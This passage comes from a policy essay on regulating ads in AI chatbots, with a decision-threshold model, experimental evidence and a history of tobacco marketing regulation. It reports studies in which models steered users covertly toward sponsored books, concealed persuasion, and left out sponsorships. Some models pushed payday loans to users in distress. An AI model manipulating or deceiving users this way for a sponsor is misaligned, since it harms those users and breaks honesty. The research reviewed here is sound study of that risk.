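p·h·[1 + (1 − s)T] > (1 − p)·b·[1 + (1 − r)T]

Let b be 1, h be 1.5 and T be 10. If a later rule has only a 30% chance of success, waiting costs 1.5 × (1 + 0.7 × 10) = 12 when the practice is harmful. If the government has a 90% chance of repealing a needless rule, acting early costs 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 2 when the practice is harmless. Acting is better if 12p is greater than 2(1 − p), which is true whenever p is above 0.14. Other values of s and r give very different thresholds:

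| What is hard to undo | s | r | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| The practice | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| The rule | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The threshold for acting early depends on whether the practice or the rule is harder to undo. It is almost the same when both are hard to undo as when neither is. So showing that a practice will be hard to stop is not enough to justify an early rule, because the rule may be just as hard to remove.

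The economists disagree because they make different assumptions about what can be reversed. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, people can abandon caution at any time but can never undo the damage (r = 1, s = 0), so the threshold falls to about 0.06. Pindyck assumed that nobody can reverse the policy but the government can still stop emissions later (r = 0, s = 1), which raises the threshold to 0.88.

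The threshold also depends on the type of rule. A labeling requirement would prevent less harm than a ban but would also give up less of the benefit. If it prevented a third of the loss and gave up a tenth of the benefit, the threshold in the first row would fall from 0.40 to 0.17. Labeling would still not be justified for a very unlikely harm, but it would be for many harms that a government only suspects.

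The calculation simplifies by treating a practice as either harmful or harmless, assuming that an early rule works perfectly, and giving losses ten periods away the same weight as losses today. It also counts harm only while the practice lasts. If a company spreads a user's private details during the first period and the damage continues for years, the first period's loss must include the later damage, which strengthens the case for acting.

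Nobody has measured s or r for chatbot ads. For sponsored placements, s depends mainly on how entrenched the ads become, and it is probably lower for promotion that a company has trained into its model. A government could raise r, for example by giving the rule an expiry date.

### If waiting does not bring knowledge

The test assumes that the government learns the truth after one period. If it never does, a government that waits will allow the practice for all eleven periods, and one that acts will keep its rule for just as long. The values of s and r then no longer affect the threshold, which is 0.40 in every row of the table. The OECD makes the general point that delay brings no gain if nothing can resolve the ignorance.

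A regulator that waits before acting on chatbot advertising could learn very little about the ads' effects, even as OpenAI learns a lot. Companies hold most of the data and have little commercial reason to publish unwelcome results.

Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that information usually costs money and arrives only if someone looks for it. A government that wants to wait therefore needs a plan for learning, such as requiring companies to share data with researchers. That requirement would itself be early regulation, though it would cost far less than a ban. Regulators can also plan for the possibility that learning goes badly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who does not know how evidence about a technology will arrive and judges policies by the worst case.

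If people can learn about a practice only by allowing it, a ban prevents them from learning. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning*, and their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. They contrast it with *independent learning*, such as studying the medicinal plants in a forest without clearing any of it. They thought independent learning was more common for environmental harms, but agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

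Both kinds of learning apply to chatbot ads. Researchers can run short experiments without any company selling ads, but the effects of years of exposure will appear only if companies sell them. If a ban stopped the government from ever learning that a practice was harmless, r would be zero. With s at 0.3, the threshold would then rise from 0.14 to 0.48, which would make the case for acting early much weaker.

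A limited trial avoids some of this loss. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of development depends on how much people need in order to learn. If showing ads to 1% of users would reveal nearly as much as showing them to everyone, a government could allow the trial and hold back the wider rollout. Acemoglu and Lensman's main model leaves this possibility out, because people learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. They suggest studying experiments in a few sectors in later work.

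Countries can also learn from one another. A country that banned ads in ChatGPT could still study their effects in the dozens of countries that currently allow them. The evidence might not transfer perfectly, since people in Brazil may respond to ads differently from people in Germany. And if every country banned the ads, there would be nothing to study.

It may also be impossible to give p a defensible value. Suppose experts put the chance that a practice is harmful anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, with no way to settle the disagreement. If the practice is much harder to undo than the rule, the threshold is 0.14, and all of them should favor acting. If the rule is much harder to undo, the threshold is 0.75, and all of them should be willing to wait. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold falls within the range of their estimates, as it does at 0.40.

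Ignorance is harder to deal with because p and h can cover only harms that someone has thought of. The OECD argues that waiting may still help when nobody knows the probabilities, since it may reveal them. But a government cannot plan to study a harm that nobody has thought of. The best it can do is avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse, as Collingridge advised.

### The precautionary principle

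The precautionary principle is meant to guide such decisions without a reliable value for p. Its strong version requires companies to prove a practice harmless first, while its weak version only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The OECD describes option value as a more formal notion of precaution, but option value depends on the chance of learning more, while the precautionary principle can support a rule even if nobody expects to learn anything.

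The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries risks. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. If a regulator holds back a new drug until it is certain the drug is safe, some patients may die without it. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

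The objection applies almost unchanged to chatbot ads, because nobody can prove that either allowing or banning them is harmless. If they are allowed, they could expose users to manipulation, and if they are banned, people could lose the free access that ads help pay for.

Some defenders of the strong version reply that it is about who must provide the proof. On this view, a company that wants to impose a risk on the public must show that it is acceptable, while a government that stops the company is not imposing a risk in the same sense. The principle then gives a definite answer. But a person who loses free access is just as badly off when a rule causes the loss, so the reply avoids paralysis by giving some harms less weight than others.

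Other replies limit when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people should guard against the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Most chatbot advertising does not meet these conditions, because a misleading hotel ad, for example, is not a catastrophe, and free access to a chatbot is a considerable benefit.

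The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. A ban on all chatbot ads could fail this consistency requirement. If a plausible risk of manipulation is enough to prohibit the ads, a plausible risk of people losing free access should be enough to prohibit the ban. A rule against secretly paid recommendations of medicines would pass more easily, because a company could still fund its free service with labeled ads beside other answers.

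Sunstein did not object to the weak version of the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty about a harm is not a reason to delay regulation. This version leaves open how the costs of acting compare with those of waiting. A government that accepts it still has to ask what a rule would cost if the harm never appeared, and whether anyone would then repeal the rule.

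## What is known about the harms and benefits of chatbot advertising

The clearest evidence of harm concerns in-answer promotion. In experiments, chatbots told to push certain products changed what many people chose, and most of those people did not notice. OpenAI says it does not sell this kind of influence. Researchers know much less about the sponsored placements it does sell. They have counted the ads and recorded which accounts see them, but have hardly begun to study how the ads affect people. They have studied the benefits even less. This makes the test for acting early hard to apply, because a government needs values for both the gain b and the harm h.

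### Steering people toward sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalog of about 5,500 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. A random fifth of the books on offer counted as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

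In the first experiment, one group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top. A second group talked to a chatbot that put a sponsored book first among its recommendations but described every book neutrally. A third group talked to a chatbot told to persuade them to choose the sponsored book. In the second experiment, both groups talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them. One group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while the other group's chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

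| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

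Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap was not statistically significant. Persuasion made a very large difference and worked about equally well with all five models. Even the concealed version, in which the chatbots toned down their sales talk, led far more people to a sponsored book than placement did.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, since only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. When people did notice bias, the books they named were usually sponsored.

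The chatbots rarely made false claims. They praised sponsored books, connected them to what the person had said, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. But the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. If these tactics did influence people's choices, a rule against false claims would miss most of the persuasion, since a flat description can be true.

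To see how much people valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points. Salvi and colleagues emphasize that most people who had kept the book still wanted it, but a drop of 5 points from roughly 35 is about one in seven of them.

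Around two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, so many evidently did not care much which book they got. People who care little are probably easier to steer than someone spending $800 on a laptop. But real advertisers would target people likely to want their product, which could make persuasion more effective than it was in this study.

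The experiment also provides little evidence about how much people lose. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average, and a person who took one probably lost very little. The loss would be larger if the chatbot steered people toward something expensive or harmful.

The size of the effect fits other research on persuasion. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomized trials in which AI was as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior. It also cites a later review of eight studies that found no significant difference between AI and people. A chatbot may therefore be about as persuasive as a competent salesperson, though customers normally know that a salesperson is selling something.

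### Whether labels help

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 61.2% without the label and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a cut of about 12 points to a rise of about 1 point. Even a 12-point cut would leave the rate near 49%, more than twice the rate with search. The two groups also took part two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than one within a single experiment.

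Labels helped people recognize promotion, roughly doubling the detection score. Still, most participants could not say which books the chatbot had promoted, even though the labels were on the screen throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot was talking. In the debriefing, people who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as people who had not, which also suggests that they had learned little from the labels.

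An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), used a less prominent disclosure. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product mentions into its answers. Each answer with an ad had a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right, which opened a window listing the products involved and explaining why the user was seeing the ad. When the researchers tested the system on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, 433 of the answers contained a product or brand placement. Users often failed to recognize the ads even with the disclosure, according to the summary in *Ads for Agents* (2026). Tang and colleagues modeled the link on search engine disclosures and did not try to find the best design, so a clearer one might work better.

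These results suggest that labeling in-answer promotion would be less effective than the earlier illustration assumed. In that illustration, a label prevented a third of the loss and gave up a tenth of the benefits, so the rule was worth having if the probability of harm was above 0.17. In the e-book experiment, labels removed only about a seventh of the increase that persuasion had caused. Using a seventh instead of a third raises the threshold to about 0.32. Labels might still be worth requiring, but a government could not count on them to solve the problem.

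The same result can't be assumed to hold for the ads in ChatGPT. They appear in a separate box under the answer, and OpenAI says they do not affect it. The closest match to these ads in the e-book experiment was the chatbot that placed a sponsored book first and described all the books neutrally. It had little influence on people, even without a label. Neither experiment tested a label on a separate ad.

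Labels may also fail to inform people when an AI agent shops for them, because the agent reads the ad and the person may never see it. *Ads for Agents* examined servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Of almost 80,000 servers that returned usable results, few contained ads. Server operators had inserted most of the ads themselves, usually as links that earn a commission, and the destinations of 65% of the 6,499 ad links were hidden.

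*Ads for Agents* reviews other experiments, which found that agents are less likely to pick an item marked "Sponsored". But an agent receives the label as ordinary text and can leave it out when it reports to the user. *Ads for Agents* proposes attaching a standard tag to each paid item, so that the user's app could display the label even if the agent omitted it.

### How models treat sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models behaved as travel assistants for a company that earns commissions from certain airlines. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the models to favor those airlines but did not require it. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

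Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference.

The models' recommendations also depended on how rich the customer seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers with well-paid jobs and 49% of the time to poorer ones. Some people may find that fair, since rich customers can more easily afford the higher price. Wu and colleagues worry that customers would pretend to be poor to get honest advice. In some tests, a few models instead recommended the sponsored option more often to poorer customers.

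In a second test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. They got facts such as prices and flight times right, but failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least willing to recommend sponsored flights, left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of cases. A regulator who tested only one of these behaviors could misjudge a model.

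The most worrying result involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A simulated user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can be given sponsorship instructions and still refuse to promote something harmful.

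Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. This helped with most models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after the instruction, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that added such an instruction and assumed it worked could end up steering more customers toward sponsored options.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. The models promoted payday lenders even more often than those in the earlier tests, in all 200 trials for the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 for the open-weight models.

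The replication also showed how much measurement errors can change such figures. Maier and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and at first they allowed it too short a reply, which produced a sponsored rate of just 4.7%. They found and fixed this error and two others, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. A second team has now reproduced the broad pattern, but small differences between models may not mean much.

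Maier and colleagues also found a simple defense. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. Anyone can ask for a table, but people won't bother unless they suspect a problem, and fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment noticed any bias. Maier and colleagues did not think that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would solve the problem of models promoting payday loans, and they saw training models not to promote such loans as the remaining option.

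These models were all instructed to favor a sponsor, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT has such instructions. The findings apply more directly to travel sites and shops that build their own assistants on another company's model, because they can write the instructions themselves and their customers cannot see them. A rule that covered only model developers would not apply to these businesses.

### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

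ChatGPT's actual ads are much easier to recognize. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a range of ad formats from obvious to hidden and puts OpenAI's approach at the obvious end.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. It was a *sock-puppet audit*, in which researchers run simulated user accounts to see how a platform treats them. It used 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In more than 127,000 conversations, the researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted companies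 rather than particular products. Retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of the ads.

In the audit, accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income (an odds ratio of 0.98). Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 4% chance means odds of 4 to 96.

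That small reduction compounds, so over a difference of $50,000, the odds shrink to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of what they were. If an account with a median income of $50,000 had a 4% chance of seeing an ad in a conversation (an invented figure), an account at $100,000 would have a chance of about 1.5%. The ratio is rounded, and if its true value were 0.975 or 0.985, the odds would shrink to 28% or 47% of what they were.

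The audit does not show why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted poorer neighborhoods, or the ad system may have valued audiences differently. The simulated people may also have talked about different things, in which case income might have had no direct effect. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

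The gap between rich and poor could be wider among real users than in the audit. The audit covered ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*), but people with more money can pay for a plan without ads.

Marketing firms have reported much higher ad rates than the audit did. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, counted ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. The same firm, Evertune, later sent ChatGPT prompts typical of shoppers, with phrases such as "best deals", and got ads in 72% of responses (*Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*). Prompts about a product's qualities produced far fewer ads.

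The rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and it may also have risen over time. Robinson found in June that prompts about games had the lowest rate of any category, at 6.7%. By September, ads were appearing in 47% of video gaming chats among US desktop users, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*. But a chat can contain many responses, so part of that increase may come from counting chats instead of prompts.

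One of these counts bears on OpenAI's principle that ads do not influence answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96.37% of cases, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reported that Google's AI Mode cited advertisers more often, in 11.53% of cases against 3.63% for ChatGPT. These figures fit OpenAI's claim but are a weak test of it, because a chatbot can recommend a company without citing it. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT recommends companies before and after they start advertising.

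The ads are also changing quickly. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI was testing a format that appears while ChatGPT is still working on a reply. An audit published in August does not measure how people respond to this format.

### Ads in sensitive conversations

OpenAI at first barred ads near health and other sensitive topics, but it later relaxed its policy on advertisers. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

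OpenAI's *Ad policies* define several kinds of sensitive conversation, including those that involve unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Another category covers personal vulnerability, which includes grief, loneliness, unstable housing and serious financial hardship.

These definitions are much narrower than "health". SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts it tried in ChatGPT. Google was far more cautious, with ads on 2.64% in its AI Mode. But SE Ranking used commercial prompts, and a person who asks for a good electric toothbrush is not revealing a sensitive condition, so the result does not show that OpenAI was breaking its own policy.

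SE Ranking also found that about one in seven ads had no connection to the subject of the prompt. The share was over half for prompts about relationships and for those about news and politics. Irrelevant ads are usually just a nuisance, but they are more troubling in these categories because a system that misidentifies the subject of a conversation might also fail to detect that someone is grieving or in debt. Alternatively, some advertisers may have chosen very broad audiences, in which case the irrelevant ads would not indicate how well the system detects distress.

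None of these counts covers the conversations that worry people most. Researchers could study these conversations with a sock-puppet audit. A simulated user could describe a bereavement or unpaid rent, and researchers could record the ads in that chat and in that user's ordinary chats over the following weeks. The later chats would help answer Senator Markey's question about what happens after a sensitive conversation ends.

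### Benefits for users

An OpenAI spokesperson said the goal of ads was "to support broader access to more powerful ChatGPT features" while keeping people's trust, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it had ads, so the benefit is whatever the ad revenue adds, such as higher message limits or better models, and any cuts to the free plan that it prevents.

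Nobody outside OpenAI can easily estimate that, because it depends on what the company would have done without ads. One promising source of evidence is the choice OpenAI gave Free users between ads and fewer messages. OpenAI can count how many users chose each option. If nearly everyone kept the ads, that would suggest that people value the extra messages more than they mind the ads, at least as far as they understand what the ads do.

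Even a small benefit per user could be large in total. If 500 million people each valued the improvement to their free plan at $5 a year (both invented figures), the total would be $2.5 billion. Much of it would probably go to people with little money, for whom a paid plan is a serious expense. If the audit is right, these people also see more of the ads, so a rule limiting ads could both help and hurt them.

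Ads may also help people discover products. ChatGPT may not mention a new company that makes a good tent, because few websites have written about it, and an ad gives the company a way to reach campers. Evertune saw ads from more than 3,000 brands in four weeks, so the opportunity is not limited to a few large companies. But researchers have not tested whether users who see ads end up with better or cheaper products than users who don't.

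The experiments could not have found such a benefit because Wu and colleagues deliberately made the sponsored flight worse value, and Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random. Real advertisers have some reason to reach people who will like what they sell, since those customers return fewer purchases and buy again. The experiments are good evidence that chatbots can influence people on a sponsor's behalf, but they cannot show how often that influence would leave someone worse off.

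Salvi and colleagues found that people who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied than people who used search. However, the chatbot users were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The added satisfaction came from the conversation, so a chatbot with no sponsors would presumably have offered it too.

User trust is harder to interpret. OpenAI can track it through surveys, cancellations and the number of people who dismiss ads, but the company also sells the ads and decides what to ask and what to publish. Stable trust would suggest that people don't feel betrayed by ads shown below answers. It would be weak evidence against hidden influence, because people in the e-book experiment were satisfied with chatbots that were steering them. Some changed their minds about the book only when the researchers told them about the steering.

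### What remains unmeasured

The e-book experiment took about 11 minutes per person, so it cannot show what happens when someone relies on the same chatbot for years. Salvi and colleagues think that with repeated use, people could come to trust the chatbot more and follow its recommendations more readily, or they could learn to discount them, as many have learned to skip the top results on a search page.

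Nobody has measured how much money people lose to chatbot advertising. In the flight tests, the sponsored ticket cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, so a customer who followed the advice would have overpaid by roughly $750. But those customers were simulated, and real ones might have checked another site. The e-book experiment used real people, but they were not spending their own money. A regulator needs an experiment in which real shoppers spend their own money at real prices and the sponsored option costs more.

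Evidence about vulnerable users is weaker still. The people who chose e-books were adults who read regularly and had passed attention checks. The payday loan tests covered a relevant situation, but they measured only what the model recommended, not whether a person behind on the rent would take the loan. Steering people in debt toward real payday lenders to find out would be unethical, so researchers may have to rely on complaints, lenders' records and interviews with borrowers.

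It is also unclear whether commercial chatbots persuade people as the experimental ones did. The experiments support a fairly high value of p for in-answer promotion, at least where the sponsored product is worse or more expensive, because the influence was strong and few people noticed it. They don't support any particular value for ChatGPT's sponsored placements. The small effect of placement in the e-book experiment is mildly reassuring, but those chatbots had no access to users' past chats, which ChatGPT's ad system can use in some countries.

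OpenAI could measure many of these effects itself by switching ads off for a random group of users for six months, then comparing their purchases, the prices they pay and their satisfaction with those of other users. Advertising companies often run such tests to learn whether ads increase sales. OpenAI could also ask customers whether they were glad they bought the product and let outside researchers see the answers.

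## How long action on tobacco marketing took after the evidence came in

Better measurements of chatbot advertising would help only if governments acted on them, and with cigarettes that took decades. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but cigarette commercials stayed on American television and radio until January 1971.

### From the first studies to the broadcast ban

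Before 1950, the information problem was real. Machines had made cigarettes cheap since the 1880s, but the diseases they cause often take decades to appear. In the 1930s most people, including many doctors, thought that moderate smoking was harmless, according to the Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*. (The Surgeon General is the US government's chief spokesperson on public health.)

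In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. In Doll and Hill's study, only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. This kind of comparison can't rule out every other explanation, so researchers also recorded the smoking habits of large groups of people and tracked their deaths. Smokers died at higher rates.

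The public soon heard about the evidence. *Reader's Digest* ran "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and cigarette sales fell for a while. Companies responded by promoting filter cigarettes, which grew from under 1% of the market in 1952 to 73% in 1968, although the advocacy group Consumers Union warned in 1958 that there was no evidence that filters reduced the risk of cancer. In January 1954 the companies also published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for more research.

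Surgeon General Leroy Burney announced in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as one cause of lung cancer. In 1959 he called smoking the main cause of the rise in the disease. His successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee to review all the research and let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, veto candidates for it. The committee concluded in its January 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer.

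How long the government delayed depends on when it had enough evidence:

| Evidence treated as sufficient | Full years until the broadcast ban (January 1971) | Full years until warnings in other ads (March 1972) |
|---|---|---|
| The 1950 studies | 20 | 21 |
| Burney's 1957 statement | 13 | 14 |
| The 1964 report | 7 | 8 |

Burney's statement seems the fairest point from which to measure the delay, because by then several kinds of study agreed and a scientific group set up by the government had accepted a causal link. By that measure, about two-thirds of the time between the first strong studies and the broadcast ban came after the evidence was good enough. If only the 1964 report counts as good enough, the delay was still seven years.

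Other countries had the same studies but acted at different times. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reports that Britain took tobacco ads off television in 1965, while Norway banned all tobacco advertising in 1975 and Finland did so in 1977. These differences suggest that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

### How a pack label replaced warnings in ads

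The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, responded to the 1964 report within months. It took almost eight years to get what it wanted:

1. In July 1964 the FTC published a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Both of the warnings it had drafted told people that smoking can lead to death, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.
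2. In July 1965 Congress overrode the rule before it took effect. The new Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act required only a label on the pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."
3. The same law barred the FTC and the states from requiring health warnings in cigarette ads until July 1969.
4. In April 1970 President Nixon signed a second law, which strengthened the pack label and banned broadcast ads from the start of 1971. It also kept the FTC from requiring warnings in other ads until July 1971.
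5. In March 1972 six cigarette companies agreed to put warnings in their ads. EBSCO calls the agreement voluntary, but Calfee (1985), writing as an economist at the FTC, described it as a consent order, which is a settlement the agency can enforce.

The pack label mentioned neither cancer nor death, and people saw it only once they were holding a pack. But the 1965 law did more harm by barring further measures than by requiring a weak label. Without that bar, the FTC could have required warnings in ads the following year.

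The labeling law also gave the companies a defense in court. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law, as amended in 1969, barred smokers from suing under state law over the lack of stronger warnings in later cigarette ads.

Smokers might not have seen warnings in ads any sooner without the 1965 law, because the companies disputed the FTC's power to make its rule and a court might have struck it down. Still, the episode shows how an early law can reduce *s*, the chance that a later rule succeeds. In the earlier invented example comparing acting with waiting, the expected loss from a harmful practice rises from 3 to 12 when *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

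### How companies produced doubt

*The science of spin* defines *manufactured doubt* as deliberately misrepresenting evidence to serve an agenda, often a company's. The tobacco industry began its campaign of manufactured doubt around the time of the Frank Statement. In 1954, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By supporting researchers who were skeptical of the link between smoking and disease, the companies could make the question look more open than it was.

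The public learned the details only decades later. Someone leaked a few thousand internal documents to a tobacco researcher in 1994, and the companies had to release millions more after settling lawsuits with 46 states in 1998. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) explains that the documents showed companies had paid researchers, developed studies and even set up their own journals. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had summed up the strategy in 1969: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and about whether nicotine is addictive.

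Legislators could put off a decision as long as they thought scientists disagreed, and cigarette sales continued in the meantime. The companies therefore did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe.

But some of the doubt was sincere. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published Burney's 1959 article and then an editorial saying that neither side had enough evidence to settle the matter. At the American Cancer Society, lay board members blocked the doctors' efforts to have the board consider whether smoking caused cancer. The documents prove that the companies tried to delay regulation, but not how much of the delay they caused.

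Voluntary marketing codes also helped the tobacco industry avoid binding rules. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that companies knew their codes did not work. They promoted the codes to head off regulation and gain access to governments. After British companies agreed to limit marketing that reached children, researchers found that many children were still seeing tobacco marketing.

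### Free anti-smoking messages

The most effective US measure of the period may have been the Federal Communications Commission's decision in June 1967 to apply its *fairness doctrine* to cigarette ads. The doctrine required broadcasters, which the commission licenses, to present both sides of controversial issues. Stations could still run cigarette commercials, but those that did also had to air the case against smoking. The decision answered a complaint from the lawyer John Banzhaf, who had asked a New York television station in 1966 for free time to respond to its cigarette commercials. The station had refused.

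From July 1967, stations broadcast anti-smoking messages for free. They ran about one for every three cigarette commercials, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020), though Quentin and colleagues put the requirement at one for every five.

The economist J. L. Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the anti-smoking messages reduced smoking by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while tobacco advertising increased it by 95. American adults then smoked an average of about 4,000 cigarettes a year, so the messages would have cut consumption by around 13%.

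That is more than the actual fall. According to figures from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, or nearly 8% in total. Hamilton's estimate can be right only if people would otherwise have smoked more each year. But the same figures imply a fall of less than 1% a year from 1964 to 1967, so the decline did speed up.

The broadcast ban then removed most of the anti-smoking messages, because stations with no cigarette commercials no longer had to air replies to them. According to the National Cancer Institute, cigarette advertising dropped by 20–30% between 1970 and 1971, and companies moved money to billboards, magazines and sports sponsorship. Cigarette consumption rose again, and the United States had no systematic national anti-smoking advertising until 2000. Hamilton concluded that the ban might have increased smoking.

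Economists disagreed about what caused the decline. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, describe a competing study that attributed all of it to a delayed reaction to the 1964 report. They also criticize earlier studies for treating the messages as either on or off, without counting how many stations broadcast.

Lewit and colleagues' own analysis covered about 5,300 Americans aged 12 to 17. Among those interviewed before the anti-smoking messages began, 14.6% smoked, compared with 12.4% of those interviewed while the messages were running. After adjusting for cigarette prices and family background, they still found that the messages had substantially reduced teenage smoking. They estimated that the broadcast ban was about as good a policy for teenagers as the messages. The evidence that the messages worked is therefore stronger than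 the evidence that the ban backfired. Even so, Congress gave up a useful measure when it adopted the ban, and it could have kept both by paying for the messages.

### Partial and comprehensive bans

Tobacco companies have long argued that advertising only moves smokers from one brand to another. Many studies seem to support them, because national cigarette consumption barely changes when advertising spending rises or falls.

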